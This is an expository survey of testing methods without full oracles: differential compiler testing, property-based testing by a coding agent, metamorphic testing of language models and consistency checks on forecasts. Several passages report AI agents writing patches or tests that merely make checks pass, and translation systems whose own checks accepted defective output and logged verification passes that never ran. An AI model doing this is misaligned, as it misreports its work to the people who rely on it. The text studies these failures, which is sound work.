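Mixing compilers can also cause failures when neither has a bug, because both must use the same convention for passing data between functions. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents rewrote CompCert in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Comparing the two compilers on 22,062 test records gave 37 discrepancies. Two came from undefined behaviour, and 35 came from calls between code compiled by CompCert and code compiled by GCC, which passed certain data differently. The results of those programs agreed when one compiler handled both sides of the call.

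Claude's compiler eventually built a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also compiled the database programs SQLite, Postgres and Redis, the video tool FFmpeg and the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. It could not build every project, and the code it generated was less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off.

A working kernel shows only that the compiler handled the code that ran, so an error in a routine that the test never used would go unnoticed. The comparison with GCC also could not test Claude's compiler on the code for the old 16-bit mode in which Linux starts on x86 processors, because the compiler called GCC for that part. Its own output for that code exceeded 60 kilobytes, against a limit of 32.

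Random programs soon exposed bugs that the kernel had not. Regehr (2026), one of Csmith's developers, cites an early test in which Claude's compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs. It also miscompiled 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a newer generator that can predict the correct output of its own programs. One bug was that the compiler treated all unsigned 32-bit numbers as fitting in the signed range, which ends at 2,147,483,647, although they go up to 4,294,967,295.

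Regehr passed shortened failing programs to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which fixed 11 bugs. Codex went badly wrong only once, on a shortened program that contained undefined behaviour. The repaired compiler then compiled about 200,000 programs from each generator without a miscompilation. If the programs are independent draws, the compiler's true failure rate on each generator's programs is probably below 15 in a million. Regehr still expected more bugs in parts of C that the generators don't cover.

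Csmith also exposed faults in another compiler written by agents. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) compared that compiler with Clang on 100 Csmith programs. The agents' compiler at first miscompiled six and failed to compile another 29. Later revisions corrected the six miscompilations and compiled all 29, but in the end seven programs exceeded the time limit under both compilers, so the comparison was inconclusive for those seven.

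### Cheaper tests and a running reference

Agents can also write the test generators. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) had them build one for NVIDIA's low-level compiler ptxas. In three days it found 40 programs that ptxas miscompiled, some probably because of the same bug. A few days of this work cost around $1,000 at pay-per-use prices. Lebar then had agents look for bugs by reading LLVM's source code, which cost more than $10,000 in a few hours. They reported bugs much faster, including a dangerous one that random tests would have been unlikely to find. But each failure from the generator was a demonstrable miscompilation, while the agents' reports depended on their judgement and were sometimes wrong. Days later, Lebar estimated that newer Anthropic software had cut the cost per serious bug to about a fifth.

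When a program is translated, the original can serve as the reference. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) tested translations from eleven AI systems against the original C programs. All eleven had released defective translations, and their own checks had accepted 86 of these. One system had recorded 90 passes from a formal verification tool, but none of those runs had reached the statement the tool was supposed to check.

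### Which conditions prose lacks

The C standard requires compilers to issue a message when a program contains certain errors, but it doesn't specify the wording. McKeeman noted that this makes the messages hard to compare across compilers. Most answers from a language model pose the same problem. A tester can generate questions automatically and put them to several models, but no standard determines the answer, and no checksum can show whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

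Reduction is also harder, because cutting a sentence from a failing prompt may change what a good answer would be, much as cutting a line from a C program can make its behaviour undefined. No tool can reliably detect when a cut has changed a prompt in this way. Carlini's method also needed trusted replacements for individual files and a kernel that visibly failed when a file was wrong. A lawyer could replace half the paragraphs of a doubtful brief with trusted ones, but the brief would still read smoothly if one false paragraph remained.

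## Python libraries checked against properties they should satisfy

Most functions in a Python library, unlike C compilers, have no rival implementations to compare, but a tester can often check properties that their outputs should satisfy. In property-based testing, the tester writes a property and describes the valid inputs, and a tool then generates many inputs and looks for one that breaks the property.

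Claessen and Hughes built QuickCheck for programs in the language Haskell, and a tool called Hypothesis later brought the method to Python. Here is a Hypothesis test of a sorting function:

```
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(numbers):
    result = my_sort(numbers)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(result, result[1:]))
```

The first line makes Hypothesis generate lists of whole numbers. The last line states the property that no number in the result is larger than the one after it.

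### Generating and shrinking inputs

Failing inputs often need reducing, as they do in compiler testing. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, extended it to do this automatically, a step now called shrinking. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020) demonstrates shrinking with the false claim that reversing a list leaves it unchanged. QuickCheck removes items and moves numbers toward zero for as long as the test still fails. Only a list with at least two different numbers can break the claim, so QuickCheck almost always reports [0, 1], whichever failing list it found first.

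Shrinking can create invalid inputs, as it did with C programs. Hughes's main example is a binary search tree, which keeps smaller keys to the left of each key and larger ones to the right. If a tree has 1 at the top and 0 on its left, shrinking the 1 to 0 leaves two equal keys and breaks the rule. Hughes therefore discards invalid trees during shrinking and tests the generator and the shrinker separately from the program.

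Random inputs can also be valid but too easy. Claessen and Hughes tested a program that matches two symbolic expressions by filling in their variables. It passed every property, but in over 95% of the relevant tests one expression was just a variable, which matches almost anything. A custom generator reduced that share to 20–25%.

### Properties that wrong programs satisfy

Testers use the word "property" broadly, and it can include metamorphic relations and comparisons with a pseudo-oracle. Four kinds are common, and a wrong program can satisfy each of them:

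| Kind | Example | A wrong program that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip | Decoding an encoded message gives back the message | Both functions return their input unchanged |
| Invariant | Filtering a list never makes it longer | The filter removes everything |
| Idempotence | Removing duplicates twice gives the same result as once | The function removes nothing |
| Agreement with a simpler method | A fast search finds the same item as checking one by one | Both skip the last item |

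Lecture slides from Chalmers, the Swedish university where Hughes works, make this point about base 64, a way of writing binary data as text. A round-trip test will catch a wrong entry in the encoder's table, but not a misunderstanding of base 64 that the encoder and decoder share.

The sorting test above has a similar gap. A function that always returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. The output must also be a permutation of the input, with the same values each appearing the same number of times.

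The number of times matters. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, give the example of a faulty quicksort. It takes the first number as a pivot, sorts the smaller and the larger numbers separately, and puts the pivot between them. Any other number equal to the pivot belongs to neither group and disappears. For the input [3, 1, 3], the pivot is 3, the smaller group is [1] and the larger group is empty, so the program returns [1, 3]. These are the verdicts on some possible outputs for that input:

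| Output | Ordered? | Same set of values? | Permutation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 3, 3] (correct) | yes | yes | yes |
| [] | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | yes | no |
| [3, 1, 3] | no | yes | yes |

Checking that the output is in order and is a permutation of the input gives a full oracle for sorting whole numbers, because only one arrangement of the values is in order. These checks are not enough for records sorted by one field, because Python's built-in sort guarantees that records with equal keys stay in their original order, and a function that swapped two of them would pass both checks.

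Hughes measured how much the choice of property matters by planting bugs in eight versions of the search-tree library. Properties that checked only whether each operation returned a valid tree missed five of the eight. They would also have passed a library in which every function returned an empty tree. Comparing each operation with the same operation on a plain sorted list caught every bug, after 5.8 random tests on average. Metamorphic properties also caught every bug, but each property that could detect a bug needed 56 tests on average. The faster method requires a second implementation, with the usual risk that both implementations fail in the same way.

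Some of Hughes's properties were wrong at first. One was that inserting two keys in either order gives the same tree. QuickCheck refuted it twice. If the keys are equal, the later value replaces the earlier one, and even if they differ, the two trees can hold the same contents in different shapes. Hughes could have dealt with the first problem by excluding equal keys from the test, but that weaker property detected only one of the planted bugs, while the corrected one detected three.

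### An agent that proposes the properties

Thinking of good properties is the main obstacle for most developers. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) gave this job to an agent, Claude Opus 4.1 running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The agent read a module's code and documentation and looked at how other code called its functions. It then proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, the agent decided whether the library or the test was at fault, then wrote a bug report or revised the test.

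The agent ran on 933 modules from 100 packages. Fifteen packages came from Python's standard library, 15 were well-known packages such as NumPy and pandas, and 70 were a random sample of the 5,000 most downloaded. The agent produced 984 bug reports.

Maaz and colleagues had Claude score all the reports, then set aside the lowest-scoring fifth and drew 50 at random from the rest. Two of the researchers assessed each one separately. They often disagreed at first, with an agreement score of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After settling their disagreements, they judged 56% of the reports to be valid bugs (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% to be both valid and worth reporting. Under a stricter scoring rubric, 21 reports got full marks, and 18 of those were valid.

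Model fees came to $5.56 per report, or $9.93 per valid bug if 56% of all reports were valid. That assumption is slightly optimistic, because the sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth of reports. If none of those were valid, the share would be 45% and the cost about $12.40 per valid bug. Neither cost includes the reviewers' time. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later post by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, describes a stricter process that took an average of one hour of expert review per bug. At $60 an hour, the cost ratio would be about 11.

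### Negative numbers from NumPy

One confirmed bug was in numpy.random.wald, which draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. This distribution describes, for example, how long a randomly moving particle with a steady drift takes to travel a given distance, so every value must be positive. When the agent tested the function with very large means, Hypothesis found negative values at a mean of 100 million and a scale of about 1.1, both of which the documentation allows. In a later run, shown step by step in Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, a mean of 265,150 and a scale of about 0.004 produced exact zeros.

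The cause was catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. Rounded to six significant digits, 1,234.567 − 1,234.561 becomes 1,234.57 − 1,234.56, or 0.01, although the true difference is 0.006. Errors like this can turn a small positive result into zero or a negative number.

The agent's suggested patch replaced negative values with zero. The agent's test checked only that no value was negative, so the patched function would have passed even though its small values were still inaccurate. Maaz and colleagues instead rewrote the calculation, which reduced the relative error by nearly ten orders of magnitude. Hypothesis's developers report that NumPy 2.3.4 included the fix.

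### When the property is wrong

An agent that proposes its own properties can misread what the code is meant to do and, like the tester Weyuker describes, check outputs against the wrong specification. This happened with python-dateutil, a library that can calculate Easter by three methods. The agent inferred that every result must be a Sunday in March or April. For the year 2480, the Julian method returned 19 April, a Friday, and the Orthodox method returned 5 May. The agent wrongly reported both as errors.

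Both dates are right. In 2480 the Julian calendar will be 16 days behind the Gregorian, so 19 April in the Julian calendar is 5 May in the Gregorian, a Sunday. The Julian method returns a Julian date, but Python works out weekdays as if every date were Gregorian. Orthodox Easter can also fall in May, as it did in 2024. Maaz and colleagues chose this report as one of only five to send to maintainers, so they missed the misreading too. The maintainers replied that the behaviour was intended.

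The test printed in the Easter report also catches and ignores every exception, including the one a failed check raises, so it could never fail. In a different run, the agent noticed it had made this mistake, removed the exception handling and found a real bug.

A wrong property can also expose a real bug. In an Amazon Web Services tool, the agent tested whether different lists always receive different hashes, which are short codes computed from their contents. The test failed because a coding error gave every list the same hash. But the agent's patch sorts the items before hashing them, so [1, 2] and [2, 1] would still share a hash, and even the repaired function would not satisfy the property.

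Maaz and colleagues tried to prevent misreadings by telling the agent to test only properties supported by the code's documentation, its comments or the way other code used it. After a failure, the agent had to check whether the input was realistic and whether the property really had that support. For the later, stricter process, they paid three experts to review the most serious reports, dropped any report that one expert doubted, and checked the rest themselves before filing them. Reviewers may still not know what a developer intended. For example, the web library requests has a class called LookupDict, which is built on Python's dictionary type but doesn't behave like a dictionary. The agent reported this as a bug, although a maintainer had explained in 2022 that it was deliberate.

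### Fewer false alarms, more missed bugs

*Agentic Property-Based Testing* estimated how often the agent's bug reports were right, but not how many bugs it missed. Jing and colleagues measured the detection rate by planting 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries. A bug counted as found if a test failed with the bug present and passed without it. The best of the nine models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 83.4%. They planted only bugs that break a documented rule, so the detection rate for bugs in general is probably lower.

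Many of the misses came from the choice of inputs. In a sample of failed attempts, 31% involved tests that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% used too narrow a range of values. Filtering out false alarms can also remove inputs that trigger a bug. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which the agent reported a failure in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that had caused it.

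Naziri and colleagues ran the 2025 agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs that included databases and compilers. They examined 30 of the failures its finished tests produced, and only nine were real bugs. For their main bug hunt, they therefore had another agent discard false alarms and merge duplicates, then read and reproduced each remaining bug themselves before reporting it. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected three, and the rest were pending. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new.

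Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, hangs or uncaught exceptions. The others were wrong results, which a tester can recognize only by knowing something about the right answer. For example, the database ArangoDB has a function that replaces one piece of text with another. The agent compared it with Python's replace function and found that ArangoDB returned "null" instead of an empty text when the input was empty.

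Properties inferred from code also miss bugs where the program consistently applies the wrong rule. In *Spec-Driven PBT*, Shukla, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an agent write its first properties from a product's requirements before it opened the code. They compared it with a version of the 2025 agent that saw only the code, using 25 applications built by coding agents. The agent that started from requirements found 126 probable bugs and the code-only agent found 113, but only 70 were the same. A language model judged which failures were real, and the researchers agreed with it on all 25 bugs they checked by hand.

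Both agents found a fault in a chat application that lets members with the right permission remove others from a group. The program hid the "remove" button when two members had equal rank, but still carried out the removal if it received a request. The agent that saw only the code tested whether the button and the removal followed the same rule, and proposed blocking the removal. That change would have made its test pass, but the requirements allow a member to remove someone of equal rank, so the actual fault was hiding the button.

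## Language tasks checked by changing the input

A tester who doesn't know what a good answer looks like may still know how changing the question should affect the answer. Metamorphic testing, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, uses that knowledge. They assumed that a program still contained a fault even if its output looked correct, and built new inputs from the original to expose the fault.

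One of their examples is a program that finds a number's position in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, the program correctly reports that 25 is in sixth place. The tester then searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, which must be in fifth and seventh place. The program reports that neither is in the list, because it skips one number too many whenever it moves to the upper half.

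Later writers named the parts of such a test. The tester starts with a source input and edits it to make a follow-up input. The input relation says how the two inputs must be linked, and the output relation says how the two outputs must then be linked. For a program f and inputs x1 and x2,

if R_in(x1, x2) holds, then R_out(f(x1), f(x2)) must hold.

In the list example, the inputs are neighbouring numbers and the outputs must differ by one.

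### Two edits to one sentence

Suppose a model reads "Alder acquired Birch" and has to name the buyer. The tester can paraphrase the sentence as "Birch sold itself to Alder", and the answer must stay the same. The tester can also swap the parties, giving "Birch acquired Alder", and the answer must change. Each edit catches a mistake that the other misses:

| What the model does | Original | Paraphrase | Swap | Relation violated |
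|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the buyer | Alder | Alder | Birch | neither |
| Always names Alder | Alder | Alder | Alder | swap |
| Names whichever company comes first | Alder | Birch | Birch | paraphrase |
| Names the company that the buyer bought | Birch | Birch | Alder | neither |

The model in the last row gets all three sentences wrong and satisfies both relations.

### The LLMORPH study

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, searched 1,024 papers for relations of this kind. They found 191, covering 24 language tasks, and built LLMORPH, a tool that applies 36 of them. They used it on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text.

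The tool ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4 (the November 2023 version), Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 Mixtral. These are old models, so the study is better evidence about the method than about current models' errors. On average, 18% of tests violated their relation, from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%, with the highest for swapping two parties in a one-way relationship, as in the acquisition example.

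Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, give an example from GPT-4o. The passage said that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked which geological features glaciers form. The model first answered "unknown", then answered "cirque" after the tool inserted some extra spaces. Cho and colleagues count "cirque" as the error, on the ground that cirques form glaciers and not the other way round. The test itself shows that the two answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. Another tester might have blamed the first answer, because glaciers do carve cirques, although the passage doesn't mention it.

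Somewhat newer models have the same weakness. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies published up to April 2026. In one of these studies, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their yes-or-no answers more than 30% of the time in some settings after small edits such as typos and synonyms.

### Why a violation may not be an error

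Cho and colleagues inspected 937 of the violations by hand and judged about 62% to be real faults. They sampled every combination of model, task and relation equally, so the 62% is an average across combinations rather than the share of real faults among all violations. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% depending on the relation and task.

The most common cause was an edit that changed the meaning. One edit was supposed to add a harmless misspelling, but it changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", which a reader might not understand. An edit can also be harmless in one task and not in another. Replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" doesn't change the meaning of a factual question, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may correctly raise its sentiment score.

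Even a low rate of bad edits matters when a tester makes many edits to each input. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model paraphrase questions and used automatic checks to discard any paraphrase that changed the meaning. For school mathematics problems, human reviewers agreed with the checks 92% of the time. Each problem had about eight paraphrases. If 8% of paraphrases changed the problem, and did so independently, all eight would keep the original meaning for only 51% of problems (0.92^8).

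Faghih and colleagues then required a second model, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase. They measured the share of problems on which a model's most common result (right or wrong) across the wordings differed from its result on the original. With this extra check, the share fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but stayed at about 13% for the much weaker GPT-3.5. Bad paraphrases may therefore account for much of the inconsistency in strong models, which make few errors of their own.

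A second cause of false alarms is that two different outputs can both be acceptable. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I may answer "son" to one wording of the question and "successor" to another. Such mismatches caused 24% of the false alarms in the relation-naming task. Numerical rules, such as those that a set of forecast probabilities must obey, avoid this problem.

The remaining cause is the comparison itself. LLMORPH compares free-text answers by having a small language model turn each one into a list of numbers. It then computes the cosine similarity of the two lists, a and b:

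similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

The cosine similarity of the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. LLMORPH treats answers that score above 0.8 as equivalent and those below 0.4 as different. A pair that scores 0.6 would therefore violate both a relation that requires the same answer and one that requires a different answer. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because "unknown" and a reply with the same meaning scored too low to count as equivalent.

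The thresholds also determine what the test misses. Cho and colleagues set them on trial data at the level that caught 75% of the real violations, so the other quarter passed. Terragni (2026) writes in *From Untestable to Testable* that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. Changing the measure or a threshold changes which answers pass, even if the model and the relation stay the same.

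Multiple-choice answers can be compared without a similarity score, but a program still has to extract the model's choice from its reply. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) warns that a crude parser takes the first capital letter, so it reads "Answer: C" as A. If every reply began with "Answer", that parser would record A every time, and the model would appear perfectly consistent whatever it chose.

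Repeating a test doesn't separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 violations nine more times, and 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the violations they had inspected by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed every time. False alarms caused by a bad edit were the most persistent, at 46%, because every run used the same bad edit.

### The same wrong answer to every wording

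The main errors these tests miss are wrong answers that the model repeats however the tester words the question. The datasets in the LLMORPH study came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could measure what the tests missed. In question answering, the model's answer to the source input was wrong in 24% of tests, and in seven-eighths of those the relation still held. The tests also found some errors that the labels could not. In about 11% of tests across all four tasks, the answer to the source input was right but the relation failed, usually because the model got the edited input wrong.

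Consistency is a sign of accuracy in some models but not in others. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 34 models multiple-choice questions, each in six wordings. On average, a model's answer changed between wordings for 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the question set. Among models with more than about 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.79. Among smaller models, the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51.

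The negative figure may be due to six small models that seem to have always picked the same option number. Their accuracy was almost identical on every question set, between 22% and 27%. A model that always picks the same option is perfectly consistent, but with four options it is right only about a quarter of the time.

Faghih and colleagues graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and recorded how often the grade varied between wordings of the same question. Suppose a tester accepts an answer only if the grade is the same for every wording. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of accepted answers that are correct. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

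| Model and questions | First answer correct | Grade varies when it is correct | Grade varies when it is not | Correct among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, SimpleQA | 16% | 44% | 23% | 12% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38% | 34% | 42% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76% | 23% | 54% | 84% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini's answers are less likely to be correct when their grades are consistent, because its incorrect grades are more consistent than its correct ones. For GPT-4.1 on the same questions, a consistent grade raises the likelihood of a correct answer by only three points. The table somewhat understates what a real test could do, because two different wrong answers both get the grade "incorrect", while a tester who compared the answers themselves would see that they conflict.

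More paraphrases don't help catch an error that the model has learned thoroughly, and neither does asking the same question repeatedly, a common way to check factual answers. Zheng and colleagues describe a tool, Drowzee, that takes facts from sources such as Wikipedia and uses logical rules to derive new ones. For example, if one person is married to another, the second is also married to the first. Drowzee then compares the model's answers with the derived facts, so it can catch an error that the model repeats consistently. But this uses the source as a reference, so the check can be no more complete or accurate than the source.

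### Relations written by models

Finding good relations used to take an expert, but language models can now propose them. In an early study that Zheng and colleagues review, ChatGPT suggested relations for nine systems. Some were correct, including some for systems that nobody had tested this way before, but a large portion were vague, unjustified or wrong. A later project, on a program used in thermal-hydraulic safety design, had the model check its own proposals and gave it corrections from experts. The model produced all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more.

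Zheng and colleagues conclude that a "validity bottleneck" may replace the shortage of relations, with people spending their time deciding which proposed relations are true. This is harder for language than for physics, because a relation about water flow either follows from the equations or doesn't, whereas "a paraphrase should not change the answer" holds for most questions but not all.

Models also write many of the edits. LLMORPH used Hermes 2, one of the three models under test, to write its more complex edits. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this may have biased the results. If a model misunderstands a sentence, it may write a paraphrase that fits the misunderstanding and then answer both versions consistently.

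### One relation, many violations to read

Terragni argues that a relation, once written, can test millions of inputs without any labelled answers. LLMORPH needs only two or three model calls per source input. One of these produces the answer itself, so checking takes about one to two times as much computation as answering, before any human work.

A person reading all 99,099 violations from the LLMORPH study at one minute each would need about 1,650 hours. Reviewing violations finds errors faster than labelling answers only if a person can judge each violation quickly. Labelling 1,000 answers from the question-answering task, of which 240 are wrong, takes 1,000 minutes at a minute each, or 4.2 minutes per error found. Metamorphic tests on the same answers would flag about 120 violations. If 62% of those are real, a person who spends one minute on each finds 74 errors, at 1.6 minutes per error.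 But judging a violation means comparing two questions and two answers and deciding whether the edit was fair. At three minutes per violation, each error takes 4.9 minutes to find, which is longer than with labelling, and most of the errors are still undiscovered.

Once people have labelled 1,000 questions, they can also reuse those labels to score every later model with little extra work, whereas each new model produces new violations of the relations, which people have to read. Relations have the greatest advantage over labels when inputs keep changing, such as in a product whose users write their own questions.

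A confirmed violation is also harder to act on than a failed test of ordinary software, which developers can often trace to a particular line of code. Terragni notes that the cause may lie in the model's training. A developer can reword the prompt or filter the outputs, but fixing the cause may require further training.

Terragni therefore suggests starting with five to ten relations suited to the product and tracking how the violation rate changes when the model or the prompt changes. This doesn't require reading every violation, and false alarms matter less if their rate stays roughly constant. A rise from 12% to 16% over 1,000 tests, for instance, is unlikely to be chance. A fall is harder to interpret, because a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer also violates fewer relations.

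## Chess positions, bail decisions and forecasts checked for consistency

A tester can compare two numbers directly, without the similarity scores that complicate tests of free text. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election, at least one forecast is too high, whoever wins. Consistency checks are most useful where nobody can supply the right answer, either because the event hasn't happened yet or because the model is better at the task than any person.

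*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied metamorphic testing to three tasks of this kind: evaluating chess positions, making legal decisions and forecasting. As in other metamorphic tests, whenever the inputs satisfy a condition P, the true answers must satisfy a condition Q, even if nobody knows those answers.

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning a football World Cup. No team can win without surviving the group stage, so to be consistent the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving it. If the model gives 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong. The check doesn't show which one, and both may be wrong.

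Fluri and colleagues mainly used conditions that always hold, so that every violation would be a real error. Such conditions produce no false alarms, but relying on them rules out many looser ones that might have exposed more mistakes.

### Chess positions

The best chess engines play far better than any human, so no person can tell whether an engine's rating of 0.3 should have been 0.4. The rules of chess still determine how some ratings must relate to each other. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates a position from −1 (a loss for the player to move) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). They used four relations:

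- **Mirrored position.** If White and Black exchange set-ups and turns, only the colours have changed, so the rating must stay the same.
- **Rotated or reflected board.** Direction matters in chess only because of pawns and castling. Without them, turning or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- **Forced move.** If a player has only one legal move, making it cannot change anyone's prospects.
- **Recommended move.** Playing the move that the engine considers best should leave its rating almost unchanged. This holds only approximately, because uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on.

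The rotated boards were random positions without pawns, and the other positions came from master-level games. The table gives the share of positions where two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Relation | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
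| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirrored position | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The top row uses the largest difference among several versions of each board, which partly explains its high rates. Large failures were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

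Engines look ahead by examining possible continuations, and more search made Leela more consistent. When it examined 400 positions before each rating, 2.6% of recommended moves changed the rating by more than 0.1. With 3,200 positions, the share fell to 0.5%. Depending on the threshold, eight times as much search reduced failures by a factor of three to seven.

Fluri and colleagues also searched deliberately for bad cases. Their program started with 1,000 random boards and selected those whose rating changed most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then swapped pieces between pairs of boards, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Out of 50,000 boards, random sampling found rating differences above 0.75 on 0.01%, while three runs of the deliberate search found them on 0.08% to 0.2%. But the deliberate search found fewer small differences: about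 9% of its boards exceeded 0.05, compared with 15% of the random ones. The deliberate search is good for finding an engine's worst mistakes, but its rates don't show how often ordinary positions fail.

Consistency is also a poor measure of playing strength. The engine Stockfish can rate positions with a neural network or with formulas written by experts. Fluri and colleagues adjusted the amount of search until both versions played about as well as Leela. The formula version needed about 50 times as much search as the neural version. The neural version's ratings of a position and its mirror image differed by more than 0.25 in 4.7% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the formula version. With equal search, the formula version lost most of its advantage in consistency, so the extra search probably explains why it was more consistent.

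### Bail decisions and sporting records

The language-model experiments used the early-2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, so their error rates are out of date, but their designs are still useful.

For the bail test, Fluri and colleagues used the records of 1,560 defendants, collected by the news organization ProPublica. They made ten altered versions of each record, five more serious and five less serious, by changing the charge or the number of earlier offences. GPT-3.5-turbo then decided whether each defendant should get bail. The test asked about bail because an extra crime can never be a reason to treat a defendant more leniently. Earlier studies had asked whether the defendant would reoffend, but that question doesn't give a strict rule, because beyond some point an extra crime might conceivably go with a lower chance of reoffending.

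For 78 of the 1,560 defendants, or 5%, at least one decision moved in the wrong direction. Most of these decisions moved to or from "undecided". Only ten reversed outright. Three defendants got bail only after their record became worse, and seven lost it after their record became better.

The low rate is weak evidence that the decisions were good. The model's only inputs were the defendant's age, sex, charge and numbers of past offences. Even a crude rule based on those inputs can be perfectly consistent, and a policy of refusing bail to everyone would pass every test.

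In a second legal test, Fluri and colleagues used a small model that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction, but paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its "no violation" predictions and 7% of its "violation" predictions.

The forecasting test included 50 questions about quantities that can move in only one direction. The men's 100-metre world record, for example, can fall or stay the same but never rise. The models forecast each quantity for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. The score for a violation was

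(1 − ρ) / 2,

where ρ is the rank correlation between the order of the forecasts and the order they should have. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. GPT-3.5-turbo scored above 0.2, the threshold for a strong violation, on 42% of these questions and GPT-4 on 16%.

That threshold is lenient. Suppose a model forecasts sprint records of 9.58, 9.55, 9.57, 9.52 and 9.50 seconds. The rise from 9.55 to 9.57 is impossible, yet ρ is 0.9 and the score is only 0.05. The percentages therefore leave out many sequences with a single impossible step.

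On negated questions, GPT-4 had strong violations in 11% of tests, compared with 53% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The gap was smaller on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A, with 59% for GPT-4 and 69% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Random variation explained only a small part of the inconsistency. When GPT-3.5-turbo was asked an identically worded question four times, strong violations occurred in 6% of tests, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

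### Ten rules and a price for breaking them

Forecasting suits this research better than chess or bail because the right answers eventually arrive, so researchers can check whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this with ten consistency rules. In the table below, F(P) is the forecast probability that P happens, and F(Q given P) is the forecast probability of Q if P happens. The last column, worked out from the rules, shows whether a forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question would pass.

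| Rule | What the forecasts must satisfy | Does 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | yes |
| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q), if P and Q mean the same | yes |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q), if P implies Q | yes |
| And | F(P and Q) is no more than F(P) or F(Q), and no less than F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | yes |
| Or | F(P or Q) is no less than F(P) or F(Q), and no more than F(P) + F(Q) | yes |
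| And-or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | yes |
| But | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | no |
| Conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | no |
| Chained conditional | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P, Q and R) | no |
| Expected evidence | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | yes |

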